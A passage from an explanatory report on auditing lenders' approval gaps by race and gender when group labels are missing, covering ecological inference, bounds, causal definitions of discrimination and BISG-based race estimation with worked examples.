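
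Fisher and colleagues work with a different assumption, that approval depends on group but not on the proxies once group is known. Applied to the example, it means that each group has the same approval rate in both areas. If p_a and p_b are the two rates, then

0.8p_a + 0.2p_b = 0.7
0.3p_a + 0.7p_b = 0.4,

and the solution is p_a = 82% and p_b = 22%. The gap is 60 points, four times the earlier estimate, and both estimates fit the data perfectly. With many areas, the second assumption has a consequence that the auditor can check, since approval rates should rise in a straight line with group a's share of applicants. But they could also lie on a straight line because the lender favors areas where more of group a live.

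Political scientists call this problem *ecological inference*. They want to know how each racial group voted, but have only vote totals and racial makeup by district. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives an example from the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist George Wallace did better in counties with more Black residents. His support came from white voters, who backed him more heavily in those counties. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him, but the county results taken at face value would mean that Black voters preferred him.

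Kuriwaki and McCartan then tested several estimation methods on election data in which they knew how each group had voted. All the methods tended to overstate the differences between racial groups, partly because Black voters in heavily Black neighborhoods had too much influence on the estimates for Black voters elsewhere. The methods might perform differently on lending data, but this result is a reason to be wary of the 60-point estimate.

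An estimate of an unidentified gap is useful to anyone who has reason to believe the stated assumption behind it, so Kallus and colleagues seem to put it too strongly when they call any single estimate of such a gap "fundamentally spurious". The worst-case bounds also have a weakness, because they treat scenarios nobody believes the same as plausible ones. The +80 in the example requires that the lender approved every member of group a in area 2 and only 10 of the 70 members of group b.

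An auditor can bound the gap using assumptions much weaker than either of the exact ones. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) proves that the true gap lies between two common estimates if certain correlations have the same sign. In the two-area example, those estimates are 15 and 60 points. The gap must lie between them if members of group a did at least as well as their neighbors in group b, and each group did at least as well in area 1 as in area 2. However, the first condition requires the auditor to assume which group the lender favors.

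Another compromise lets each group's rate vary with an area's racial makeup, but only along a straight line. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, using 459 datasets with known answers. The method narrowed the bounds by about 45% on average, and the bounds still contained the true value more than 97% of the time. These figures cover only the datasets that passed their screening rules, which excluded cases where the straight-line model visibly conflicted with the assumption-free bounds.

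### A fixed rule with visible inputs

An algorithmic lender is in one respect easier to audit than a human one, because its decision is a fixed function of its inputs, D = f(X), whereas a loan officer may react to something that no file records. If the auditor sees all of X, everyone who looks the same to the auditor got the same decision. This is one of the two conditions under which the approval gap is identified, provided the outside data also give the group shares for each value of X.

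To see how the calculation goes, start with group a's approval rate. It is the share of the group whose inputs pass the rule:

P(D=1 | A=a) = Σ f(x) P(X=x | A=a),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x. By Bayes' rule,

P(X=x | A=a) = P(A=a | X=x) P(X=x) / P(A=a).

Putting the second line into the first gives

P(D=1 | A=a) = Σ f(x) P(A=a | X=x) P(X=x) / Σ P(A=a | X=x) P(X=x).

The lender's file contains f(x) and P(X=x). It lacks only P(A=a | X=x), the share of applicants with inputs x who belong to group a. The same formula gives group b's approval rate, and the gap is the difference between the two rates.

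The lender in the earlier example approved its 100 high-income applicants and nobody else. The group totals alone would allow any gap from −100 to +100 points. If a reliable table shows that 70% of the high-income applicants and 30% of the low-income ones belong to group a, then 70 of the 100 loans went to a and 30 to b. The auditor can therefore calculate that the gap is exactly 40 points without knowing which applicant belongs to which group.

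Even if a program that takes no group label approves some borderline applicants by lottery, its decisions are independent of group given X, because applicants with the same inputs have the same chance of approval. The independence assumption is therefore true by design when the auditor has every input, though it is hard to believe when the auditor has only surnames and addresses. The assumption fails if employees intervene because of something outside the file.

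P(A | X) is hard to find. Census tables can show the racial makeup of people in an income bracket, an occupation or a neighborhood, but not of people with two late payments, a nine-year-old credit card and debt payments that take 41% of their income. The problem is worse for a model with thousands of inputs, because hardly any two applicants share the same values. The auditor only needs the average of P(A | X) among the approved and among the denied, but no public table sorts people by whether a particular lender's model would approve them.

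Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, studied cases where the outside data cover only some of the inputs. In their example, a bank bases its decisions on savings and occupation, and a census table gives ethnicity by occupation but not by savings. Many breakdowns of the population by savings, occupation and ethnicity fit both sources. They simulated 25,000 such cases with three yes-or-no variables and computed the approval gap for thousands of possible breakdowns in each.

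The resulting range always contained the true gap, but on average it was 57 points wide. Ramineni and colleagues also found that the average of the possible gaps was a good estimate of the true gap, with a mean error near zero across 25,000 simulated cases. But the mean was near zero because positive and negative errors offset each other. The errors had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the estimate could be far off for the one lender a regulator has to judge.

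Bakker and colleagues have built a dataset that links the credit records of more than 25 million people to their race, income and hometown. If it contained the inputs to a lender's model and its members resembled the lender's applicants, a researcher could in principle run the model on them and see how often each racial group would pass. Outside auditors can't do this, because the individual records are confidential. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Credit Access and Opportunity Data* (2025) describes a public version, which reports outcomes such as credit scores and delinquency rates by county, race and parental income for people born between 1978 and 1985. These summaries don't show how race relates to the full combination of the model's inputs.

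The linked data have already revealed one error caused by a proxy. The company behind the VantageScore credit score had used the racial makeup of ZIP codes to argue that its score was free of racial bias. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that finding with ZIP codes but reached the opposite conclusion when they used individual records on race.

### The bounds in real mortgage data

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on mortgages because lenders record race for these loans, which let the researchers hide the labels and compare the results with the truth. They drew a random 0.1% sample, 14,903 applications, from the 2011 and 2012 public data on white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. The sample served as the lender's file, and the full set of applications as the outside source on race. They tried county, income, and both together as proxies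 for race.

The estimated bounds contained the true gap in every comparison of one racial group with the other two. But they were wide, and none ruled out a gap of zero at the 5% significance level. Sampling error explained little of the width, because with nearly 15,000 applications the auditor would know the ends of each range quite precisely.

County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the bounds. None of the proxies predicted approval well. This is expected from the theory, since most counties contain a mix of races and a mix of approvals and denials.

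For the income proxy, Kallus and colleagues then made the mild assumption that, among applicants with the same decision, racial makeup changes only gradually with income. Under this assumption, the data implied that white applicants' approval rate was either higher than Black applicants' or roughly the same. The size of any advantage remained very uncertain, as did the direction of the gap between white and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants.

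Many real audits would have more informative data than this study did. The public mortgage data are anonymous, so Kallus and colleagues could not test Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard method of estimating race from surname and address. A surname such as Nguyen or Garcia predicts ethnicity much better than a county does, and a census tract is usually less racially mixed than the county around it. Surnames and tracts would presumably have narrowed the bounds, but it is unknown whether the narrower bounds would have excluded zero. Judging by the calculation with 95% accuracy, that would probably depend on the size of the gap and of the minority group.

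### What bounds that exclude zero would prove

When the proxies are strong enough, bounds can show which group has the higher approval rate. Suppose group a makes up 95% of area 1, where the lender approves 80 of 100 applicants, and 5% of area 2, where it approves 40 of 100. The gap is smallest if the lender approved all five members of group b in area 1 and rejected all five members of group a in area 2. Group a's approval rate would then be 75% and group b's 45%, so the gap is at least 30 points. In the opposite case, the rates would be 85% and 35%, so the gap is at most 50 points.

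Kallus and colleagues found a case like this in medicine. They examined an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,891 patients. Among patients who needed a high dose, they asked whether the algorithm was equally likely to recommend one for each racial group. Certain gene variants are closely related to both race and the right dose, and with these as proxies the whole range lay below zero for Asian patients compared with everyone else. The algorithm was missing more of the Asian patients who needed a high dose, and the researchers could have established this without knowing any patient's race. (They could not settle the comparison between white and Black patients, even with the patients' other medications as additional proxies.)

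The equivalent question in lending is whether applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. Kallus and colleagues also derive bounds on this difference, but to calculate them an auditor would need to know whether each applicant would have repaid, including those the lender turned down.

For an ordinary approval gap, if both bounds were above zero, they would show that the lender approved group a at a higher rate. The lender couldn't object that the auditor had guessed wrongly about who got the loans within each area, because the bounds allow for every possibility. It could still argue that the census shares don't describe its applicants, or that the sample was too small to estimate the bounds accurately.

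A proven gap would give a disparate-impact plaintiff the first part of her case, but it would not show that race caused anyone's denial.

Bounds that include zero don't show that the lender approved both groups at the same rate. In the first two-area example, the bounds of −21 to +80 points allow a gap of 60 points as well as no gap. They do rule out an approval rate 30 points higher for group b than for group a, so a lender accused of favoring b that heavily could cite them in its defense.

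## Whether loan data can show that race or gender caused a denial

If the auditor knew every applicant's race and gender, they could calculate the approval gap by subtraction. They still wouldn't know whether race or gender caused any of the denials, because that depends on what the lender would have decided in circumstances that never arose.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing *potential outcomes*, the results that one person would get under different treatments. D(a) is the decision Dana would get as a member of group a, and D(b) is the decision she would get as a member of group b. The effect of belonging to a rather than b is D(a) − D(b). It equals 1 if she would get the loan only as a member of a, −1 if only as a member of b, and 0 if her group makes no difference.

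The lender's file contains only one of these decisions. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. One is to assume that the object under study behaves the same way each time, as most people do when they flick a switch off and on and conclude that it controls the light. The other is to settle for an average effect over many people. If treatments are assigned at random, the people who got one show roughly what would have happened, on average, to the people who got the other.

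Lending software makes the light-switch approach unusually easy. An auditor who can run the program can change one field in Dana's application, run it again and compare the two decisions, which would be harder with a loan officer, who would remember her first application. But the auditor has to know which field to change, and no field in the file can be changed to show what Dana's application would be if she were of another race.

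### What "changing race" could mean

Holland thought this question had no answer. In his view, something can be a cause only if it could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, a position statisticians sum up as "no causation without manipulation". Coaching before an exam meets his condition because a teacher can give or withhold it, but he thought race and gender do not, because a person whose race or gender changed would no longer be the same unit of study. On this view, "She did well on the exam because she is a woman" can only mean that women did better than men on average.

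In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland used race in causal studies to compare whether a treatment affects racial groups differently, rather than as a cause. An auditor who followed him would not ask whether race caused Dana's denial, but she could ask how approvals would change if the lender dropped its minimum income, and whether the change would help one group more than another.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, suggests that the problem with defining the effect of race is often that too many possible experiments could measure it. One imagined experiment alters a fetus's genes so that the child grows up as a member of another race. That child would live a different life and might never apply for this loan. Another imagined experiment changes the name on the application. These experiments would have different results, so "the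 effect of race" has little meaning until a researcher specifies which experiment to consider.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, chose the decision-maker's perception as the treatment. We then only have to imagine that the loan officer believes Dana belongs to another race, not that Dana is a different person. The treatment begins when the officer first perceives her race. Everything before that, such as her schooling and her debts, stays the same.

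Greiner had explained in a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, that this move works well only if we are willing to clear the decision-maker of responsibility for whatever happened before that moment. The law typically does this for employers, who don't have to answer for other people's discrimination even if it left some applicants with less education. It may be less willing to excuse a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest. The approach also needs an identifiable decision-maker. A single lender meets this requirement, since a post on the same blog, *Causation and Manipulation, V*, accepts a jury or a single firm, though not "the set of all employers in the United States".

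### The objection that race is not a separate trait

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that a researcher cannot change a person's perceived race while holding everything else constant. On their account, race is a social category that grew out of unequal treatment, so perceiving someone as Black involves more than perceiving skin color or ancestry. It also involves beliefs about where the person lives, what she earns and how often the police stop people like her, and these beliefs change how the reader interprets the rest of the file. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black, and others in which Black-sounding names prompted beliefs about social class.

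In one of their examples, a prosecutor has two arrest files, one for a Black suspect and one for a white suspect. Police arrested both in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects to find the Black suspect there but not the white one, so giving both files the same location makes the prosecutor see the suspects differently, even though the files match.

A loan officer might read an income of $40,000 as a temporary dip for a white applicant but as normal for a Black applicant. On this view, an auditor who compares applicants with equal incomes is assuming that they deserve equal treatment, rather than isolating race. Most people would accept that assumption for income, but it is less obvious for address, because lenders once had so much influence over who could live where. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject tests of discrimination, but they want researchers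 to state and defend the idea of fair treatment behind each test.

Kohler-Hausmann had gone further in 2019, when she concluded that discrimination should not be defined as the effect of race on a decision. She described a society in which commoners step off the sidewalk for Royals, who wear purple capes. An anthropologist who thought the cape explained this behavior would have misunderstood the society.

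Weinberger replies that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to test whether pedestrians treat Royals differently, because the cape signals rank, just as a name on a job application signals race. He thinks the test works even though rank is a social invention. The value people attach to authentic paintings is also a social invention, and a researcher could test it by labeling an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer. Weinberger also makes the practical argument that the law needs some counterfactual to distinguish an employer who rejects a candidate because of race from one who simply dislikes her.

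He also concedes that it can be unclear what a fair test of gender's effect should hold constant. Some academics restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than to the original, partly because he smiled so much. People judge smiles differently in men and women, so it is unclear whether a fair test should have kept the smiles.

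A similar doubt arises when an employer fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, but a woman married to a woman would not. Weinberger accepts that facts about the employee cannot determine which comparison to use. He and his opponents agree that someone has to decide which features to hold fixed, and that statistics cannot determine the choice.

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, disputes an assumption behind much of this debate, that a causal effect must hold all else equal. A researcher can instead compare how a decision-maker responds to a Black applicant with the income and address typical of Black applicants and to a white applicant with those typical of white applicants. Leavitt argues that this comparison, which he calls the within-race effect, is just as causal as a comparison of applicants with identical finances, because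 in both cases the same decision-maker responds to two different files. The choice of comparison can change a study's conclusion. When he reanalyzed a campaign experiment, the within-race effect showed that Hispanic voters favored a Hispanic candidate, but the comparison with all else equal showed no detectable preference.

Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, prefers to replace most claims that race caused something with claims about specific mechanisms. This is useful advice for an auditor because, if she has the model, she can check a claim such as "the use of ZIP codes lowered approvals in group b."

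### What remains of the dispute for a blind model

A *blind model* is a risk model that does not take race or gender as an input. If a lender bases its decisions only on such a model, the direct effect, which is the effect of changing only an applicant's group label, is zero by construction.

Greiner and Rubin's experiment can't be applied here, because nobody perceives Dana's race when the program makes its decision. Much of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument doesn't apply either, because it is about people who read the same fact differently depending on whom it concerns, whereas a program returns the same score for the same inputs. Their point about fairness still applies, because a lender that treats equal inputs equally has taken a position on how to treat people with unequal histories.

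Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. An auditor could apply this approach to the model's inputs by changing Dana's address from Northside to Eastside and running the model again. If the decision changes, the address caused the change. Calling this an effect of race requires a further argument, and Weinberger sets aside redlining and other discrimination through proxies as more complicated than the cases he analyzes.

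Under Leavitt's definition, if the approval rule is fixed and the auditor takes the applicants' own data as typical of their groups, the within-race effect equals the approval gap. This gap is the share of group a whose inputs pass the rule minus the same share of group b. A blind model can therefore have a direct effect of zero and a large within-race effect. The within-race effect measures how the lender responds to the two groups' typical applications, but it doesn't explain why those applications differ.

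### One approval gap, two explanations

Suppose a blind rule approves all high earners and no one else. If high earners make up 60% of applicants in group a and 40% in group b, the approval gap is 20 points. The *total effect* of group is how much the approval rate would change if people had belonged to a rather than b all along, including any change due to effects on their incomes.

Suppose first that employers pay members of group b less because of their group. If these people had belonged to group a, 60% of them would have been high earners. The total effect is then 20 points, all of it due to the difference in income.

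Now suppose incomes depend on the region a family comes from. Two-thirds of group a come from a prosperous region, compared with one-third of group b, because families there are more likely to belong to a. In both groups, 80% of people from the prosperous region and 20% of everyone else are high earners. Group a's share of high earners is ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%, and group b's is ⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 20% = 40%. Changing a person's group but not her family's region would leave her income unchanged, so the total effect is zero.

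The lender's records are identical in both cases, even if they include everyone's true group, so no test of those records can show which explanation is correct.

Recording each applicant's region would not settle the matter. The auditor would find that the two groups earn the same within each region, which fits the second explanation. But the same figures for group, region, income and approval could also arise if landlords in the prosperous region had turned away members of group b. Region would then be a step on the path from group to income, and the total effect would again be 20 points. To decide between the two explanations, the auditor has to learn from history whether region influenced group or group influenced region.

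| What changes from group b to group a | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|
| Only the group label (direct effect) | 0 points |
| The whole application, from one typical of b to one typical of a (within-race effect) | 20 points |
| Group membership all along, if it affects income (total effect) | 20 points |
| Group membership all along, if a shared background explains the income difference (total effect) | 0 points |

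The approval gap doesn't set an upper limit on the total effect either. Suppose the groups are equal in size. The records show how members of a fared, but not how members of b would have fared if they had belonged to a. Anywhere from none to all of them might have got loans, so the approval rate if everyone belonged to a is between 30% and 80%. By the same reasoning, the rate if everyone belonged to b is between 20% and 70%. The total effect is the first rate minus the second, so it could be anything from −40 to +60 points. Without further assumptions, this range is always 100 points wide, however many applicants there are.

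Discrimination could still have played a part in a denial even if the total effect of race were zero. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) points out that there is no natural point from which to start measuring the effect of race, because the race of a child's parents might also matter. If discrimination kept the parents poor, a comparison that changed only the child's race would miss that discrimination.

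Family background complicates the analysis less for gender than for race. Brothers and sisters come from the same families, so differences in family background can't explain much of the income gap between men and women in the whole population. They may still explain part of the gap among loan applicants, because men and women may differ in who decides to apply.

Some fairness researchers divide the total effect by path, so that they can allow an effect through income, for example, and forbid one through address. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) notes that these methods assume a known causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables affect which. The auditor in the regional example doesn't have that diagram.

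### When past decisions reveal a direct effect

Many lenders let employees override the model, and many auditors cannot read the program. In either case, auditors have to estimate the direct effect of race or gender from past decisions. Gaebler and colleagues, writing about prosecutors, state two conditions under which this works. The conditions also apply to lenders.

The first is *subset ignorability*. Among applicants with the same recorded inputs X, the group label must carry no further information about what the lender would decide under either label. This holds if X includes everything that influenced the lender apart from the label. The second is *overlap*, which means that both groups appear at every value of X found among the applicants. The average direct effect is then

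Σ [P(D=1 | A=a, X=x) − P(D=1 | A=b, X=x)] P(X=x),

where the sum runs over the applicants' inputs. The auditor compares the two groups' approval rates at each value of X and averages the differences. In the earlier example of a lender who favored group b by ten points at each income level, the formula gives −10 points, although group a had the higher approval rate overall. The answer is right only if the lender considered nothing besides income and group. (An auditor without group labels must also estimate A before she can use the formula.)

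Earlier discrimination doesn't necessarily prevent an auditor from measuring a lender's own discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues simulated prosecutors who received cases from police officers whose arrests and reports were biased. The estimates of the prosecutors' own bias were accurate when they included everything the prosecutors had read, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Without the officers' reports, the intervals contained it only 1% to 30% of the time. In lending, an employer's discrimination may have lowered an applicant's income, but an auditor who has that income on file can still measure any discrimination the lender added.

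Selection into applying biases an audit when it depends on something the lender considered but the auditor can't see. Suppose half of each group have steady jobs, which the lender considers but the auditor's file omits. Among people with the same income, the lender approves 80% of group a's members with steady jobs and 40% of the others. For group b the rates are 60% and 20%, so the direct effect of group membership is 20 percentage points.

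If everyone applies, group a's approval rate is 60% and group b's is 40%, and the auditor correctly finds a difference of 20 percentage points. But if members of group b without steady jobs don't apply because they expect to be refused, group b's approval rate rises to 60% and the auditor finds no difference.

Adding job status to the file would reveal the 20-point gap among people with steady jobs. It would not help with people without steady jobs, because none of those in group b applied, so overlap fails and there is no one to compare. The auditor can drop applicants without steady jobs, but her estimate then covers only those with them. Regression studies in general face the problem of how much bias leaving out a variable like job status causes in practice.

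With a blind model, the direct effect is zero no matter who applies, but selection can still hide unequal access to credit. Under the earlier rule that approves only high earners, if half of group b's low earners don't apply, then out of every 100 people in group b, 70 apply and 40 get loans. Group b's approval rate is then 57%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, although group b gets no more loans than before. To measure a total effect that covers both applying and approval, an auditor would have to count the people who didn't apply, and the lender has no records on them.

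Gaebler and colleagues also tried the method on 25,918 real felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. After adjusting for the details of each case, they estimated that prosecutors were 0.8 percentage points less likely to charge Black suspects than white suspects, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +0.2. They took this as evidence that perceived race had a limited effect on charging.

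Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the comparison holds the number of prior arrests fixed. Police may have arrested a Black suspect more often for the same conduct, so a prosecutor who treats equal records equally may be passing on that earlier discrimination. This challenges the conclusion that prosecutors treated people fairly, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. A lender's use of credit history is open to the same objection.

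### What each legal claim has to prove about causes

Disparate treatment is the legal claim closest to a direct effect of race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues consider their measure a close match for disparate treatment, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute that the two are the same. If the model does not use race or gender and no human overrides its decisions, a plaintiff alleging disparate treatment can only argue that the developer deliberately used a proxy. That is a causal claim about the developer, for instance that he would have left surnames out of the model if they had not revealed ethnicity.

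A disparate-impact plaintiff must prove that a practice caused a disparity. Holland allowed this kind of causal claim, since a lender can keep an income requirement or drop it. If the lender in the example approved everyone, the gap would fall from 20 points to zero. The income requirement therefore causes the gap, whether employers or family background caused the difference in incomes. An auditor with the program can measure this effect by running a different rule on the same applications.

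Neither claim requires estimating the total effect of race. A lender accused of disparate impact can't defend itself merely by showing that it didn't help lower anyone's income. In this respect, the lender is more like the university in Greiner's comparison than the employer. The CFPB's 2026 rule instead treats lenders like the employer.

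## Estimating race and gender from names and addresses

When a lender's file doesn't record race or gender, auditors usually estimate them from names and addresses. BISG, the standard method for race, gives each applicant a probability of belonging to each racial group. Even when these probabilities are accurate, an auditor who uses them can badly overestimate or underestimate the gap in approval rates between groups.

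### The BISG formula

The Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of common surnames and of each neighborhood. BISG combines the two with Bayes' rule. If s is an applicant's surname and g the area where she lives, the probability that she belongs to group r is

P(A=r | s, g) = P(s, g | A=r) P(A=r) / P(s, g).

No census table shows how often each surname occurs in each neighborhood by race, so P(s, g | A=r) is unknown. BISG gets around this by assuming that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, which means P(s, g | A=r) = P(s | A=r) P(g | A=r). After a second use of Bayes' rule on the surname, the formula becomes

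P(A=r | s, g) = P(A=r | s) P(g | A=r) / Σ P(A=k | s) P(g | A=k),

where the sum runs over all groups k. P(A=r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to group r. P(g | A=r) is the share of the whole group that lives in area g, which is different from the group's share of the area's residents.

Suppose Dana's surname is Jackson and her census tract is home to 5 of every million Black Americans and 13 of every million other Americans, so about 5% of its residents are Black. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) note in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that 53% of people named Jackson are Black. Multiplying the surname shares by the tract figures gives 0.53 × 5 = 2.65 for Black people and 0.47 × 13 = 6.11 for everyone else, so the probability that Dana is Black is 2.65 / (2.65 + 6.11), or 30%. If her tract were home to 60 of every million Black Americans and 5 of every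 million others, the probability would be 93%.

The independence assumption is only roughly true, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The racial categories are also broad, with people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent all in one Asian group in BISG. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

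Surnames also predict race less accurately for some groups than others. Black and white Americans share many surnames, largely because of slavery. About 12% of Black Americans have one of the group's ten most common surnames, and Jackson is the only one of the ten that belongs mostly to Black people. In North Carolina, where voters report their race, McCartan and colleagues found that choosing the most likely group from BISG was correct for about 80% of voters. That is only about nine percentage points more accurate than labeling everyone white, since 71% of the voters were white.

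One extension, called BIFSG, multiplies each product by P(f | A=r), the share of group r with the applicant's first name. It predicts race somewhat better, but Greenwald and colleagues found that the most common source of first-name data covers only 4,250 names. The census surname list has 151,671 names and still omits about a tenth of the population. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) shows that BISG's errors varied with neighborhood income for voters whose surnames were missing from the list. Language models that compare an unlisted name with similar ones reduced the errors at every income level.

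### Gender from first names

Gender is easier to estimate because most first names belong mainly to one sex. The auditor needs only the share of people with a given name who are women:

P(woman | f) = women named f / all people named f.

The Social Security Administration publishes counts of babies by name, sex and year of birth. The year matters because some names have shifted from boys to girls over time. Lenders may ask applicants their age, so an auditor can often match the year as well as the name. If 850 of every 1,000 babies named Dana in a given year were girls, an applicant named Dana born that year has an 85% probability of being a woman. The applicant's address would add almost nothing to this estimate, since men and women live in the same neighborhoods.

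The method works badly for names that are rare in American birth records, including those of many immigrants. It also estimates sex recorded at birth, which may differ from an applicant's gender. An auditor can check the estimates against the titles, such as Ms. or Mr., that some applicants chose on the form, although people who answer an optional question may not be typical.

### From probabilities to an approval gap

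The simplest way to use the probabilities is to give each applicant the label of her likeliest group, which would count Dana as non-Black. A stricter version requires a probability above some threshold and drops everyone else. With a threshold of 80%, Dana would drop out of the audit. The main alternative is to weight people by their probabilities, so that Dana counts as 0.3 of a Black applicant and 0.7 of a non-Black one. The weighted approval rate of group u is then

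Σ P(A=u | Z) D / Σ P(A=u | Z),

where both sums run over all applicants. Coots and colleagues used these weights in their audit of a lending platform, with likeliest-group labels as a check. (The platform's data gave no racial probabilities at all for about 15% of borrowers.)

Chen and colleagues used their two lending examples, described earlier, to show how these methods can go wrong. In this version, everyone with a high income lives in one neighborhood and everyone with a low income lives in another. Group a makes up 70% of the first neighborhood and 30% of the second, and the auditor knows only where each applicant lives.

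In the first example, the lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, and the true gap is 40 points. An auditor who assigns each person to their most likely group will label everyone in the high-income neighborhood a and everyone in the low-income neighborhood b. The estimated approval rates are then 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. This estimate is too large because it counts 30 approved members of group b as members of a, and 30 rejected members of a as members of b.

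In the second example, the lender favors group b by ten points at each income level, but group a still has the higher overall approval rate, 55% against 45%. The approval rate is 73% in the high-income neighborhood and 27% in the low-income one. Assigning each applicant to their most likely group therefore gives a gap of 46 points, although the true gap is 10.

Weighting does better in both cases. In the first, the results are 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70% for group a and 30% for group b, which is exactly right. In the second, they are 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% = 59.2% for group a and 40.8% for group b.

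| Lender | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all high earners and nobody else | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favors group b by ten points at each income | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |

Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for the error of the weighted estimate. As the number of applicants grows, the estimated approval rate of group u differs from its true rate by

−E[Cov(1{A=u}, D | Z)] / P(A=u),

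where 1{A=u} equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. With two groups, the covariance between being in group a and getting approved, within one neighborhood, is the product of the two groups' shares there and the difference between their approval rates. In the second example it is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.021 in both neighborhoods. Each group is half of all applicants, so the estimate for a is 0.021 / 0.5 = 4.2 points too high and the estimate for b is 4.2 points too low. The two errors add 8.4 points to the true gap of 10, which gives 18.4.

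The direction of the error depends on which group does better within a neighborhood. In this example the lender favors b, so weighting overstates a's advantage. If members of a did better than their neighbors in b, weighting would understate the gap. That seems more likely at most lenders when a is white applicants and b is Black applicants. The error disappears if people with the same Z have the same chance of approval regardless of group, as they do when Z includes every input to a fixed rule.

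The formula also explains why the problem is smaller for gender. Suppose every first name is 98% male or 98% female, men and women apply in equal numbers, and men do ten points better than women with the same name. The product of the two shares is then about 0.02 instead of 0.21, and weighting understates the gap by only 0.8 points.

The error from likeliest-group and threshold labels is more complicated, because it depends both on differences between groups within a neighborhood and on differences between members of the same group who live in different places. Chen and colleagues measured both in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the census tract as the only proxy for race. Threshold labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The main reason for the overstatement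 was that the labels mostly picked out Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated, and these applicants were approved less often than those living elsewhere.

A higher threshold made this worse. The labels were more accurate, but a 90% threshold left 63% of applicants unlabeled, and those it labeled came from the most segregated tracts. A lower threshold came closer to the truth only because the two sources of error happened to offset each other, which an auditor can't count on with another lender.

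### Tests against known race

The best-known evidence that BISG overstates disparities comes from mortgages, where researchers can repeat an analysis with applicants' recorded race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reviews this work. Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2018) both ran regressions on mortgage data with self-reported race and again with BISG estimates, and both tended to find larger racial disparities with BISG. Baines and Courchane did their study for the American Financial Services Association, a trade group of consumer lenders.

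Greenwald and colleagues found the opposite in small-business lending. They studied applications made from 2017 to 2019 through Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards each application to several lenders. The data did not include race, so the researchers collected photographs of applicants, mostly from LinkedIn. They trained a model to classify the applicants as Black or non-Black and reviewed every image by hand, which gave them labels for about 12,000 applicants.

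Lenders approved 8.5% of applications from non-Black applicants and 6.2% from Black applicants when race was identified from photographs, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. When race was estimated with BISG, the rates were 8.3% and 7.0%, a gap of 1.3 points, so BISG understated the gap by 43%.

This result depends on the photographs being a good guide to race. To test them, Greenwald and colleagues used loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, the federal pandemic relief scheme for small businesses, in which some borrowers reported their race. The labels from photographs had a correlation of 0.87 with borrowers' own answers. BISG did much worse. Of the borrowers who reported being Black or whom BISG labeled as Black, only 26% were in both groups. BISG wrongly labeled another 46% as Black and missed the remaining 28%.

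BISG can be more accurate than these error rates suggest, because Greenwald and colleagues assigned labels by lottery. Someone with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of getting that label. This mislabels more people than choosing the most likely group, though on average it gives the same approval rates as weighting by probability. Chen and colleagues' formula therefore predicts the understated gap if Black applicants were approved less often than other applicants with similar names and addresses. The sample is also unusual because it includes only business owners whose LinkedIn profiles matched their applications.

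BISG was more likely to fail to identify Black applicants as Black if they had postgraduate degrees or lived in richer areas, and more likely to label non-Black applicants as Black if they lived in poorer, more heavily Black areas.

A lender judged by BISG estimates could exploit this, because it gets credit for approving anyone with a high estimated probability of being Black, whatever the person's race. Greenwald and colleagues simulated a lender with a true approval gap of 4.4 points. When the regulator required equal approval rates as measured by BISG, the measured gap disappeared, but a true gap of 1.1 points remained. On Lendio, conventional lenders compared more favorably with online lenders when race was estimated by BISG than when it was estimated from photographs. This is consistent with lenders exploiting BISG, but the researchers acknowledge that there are many other possible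 reasons.

### Estimated race in regressions

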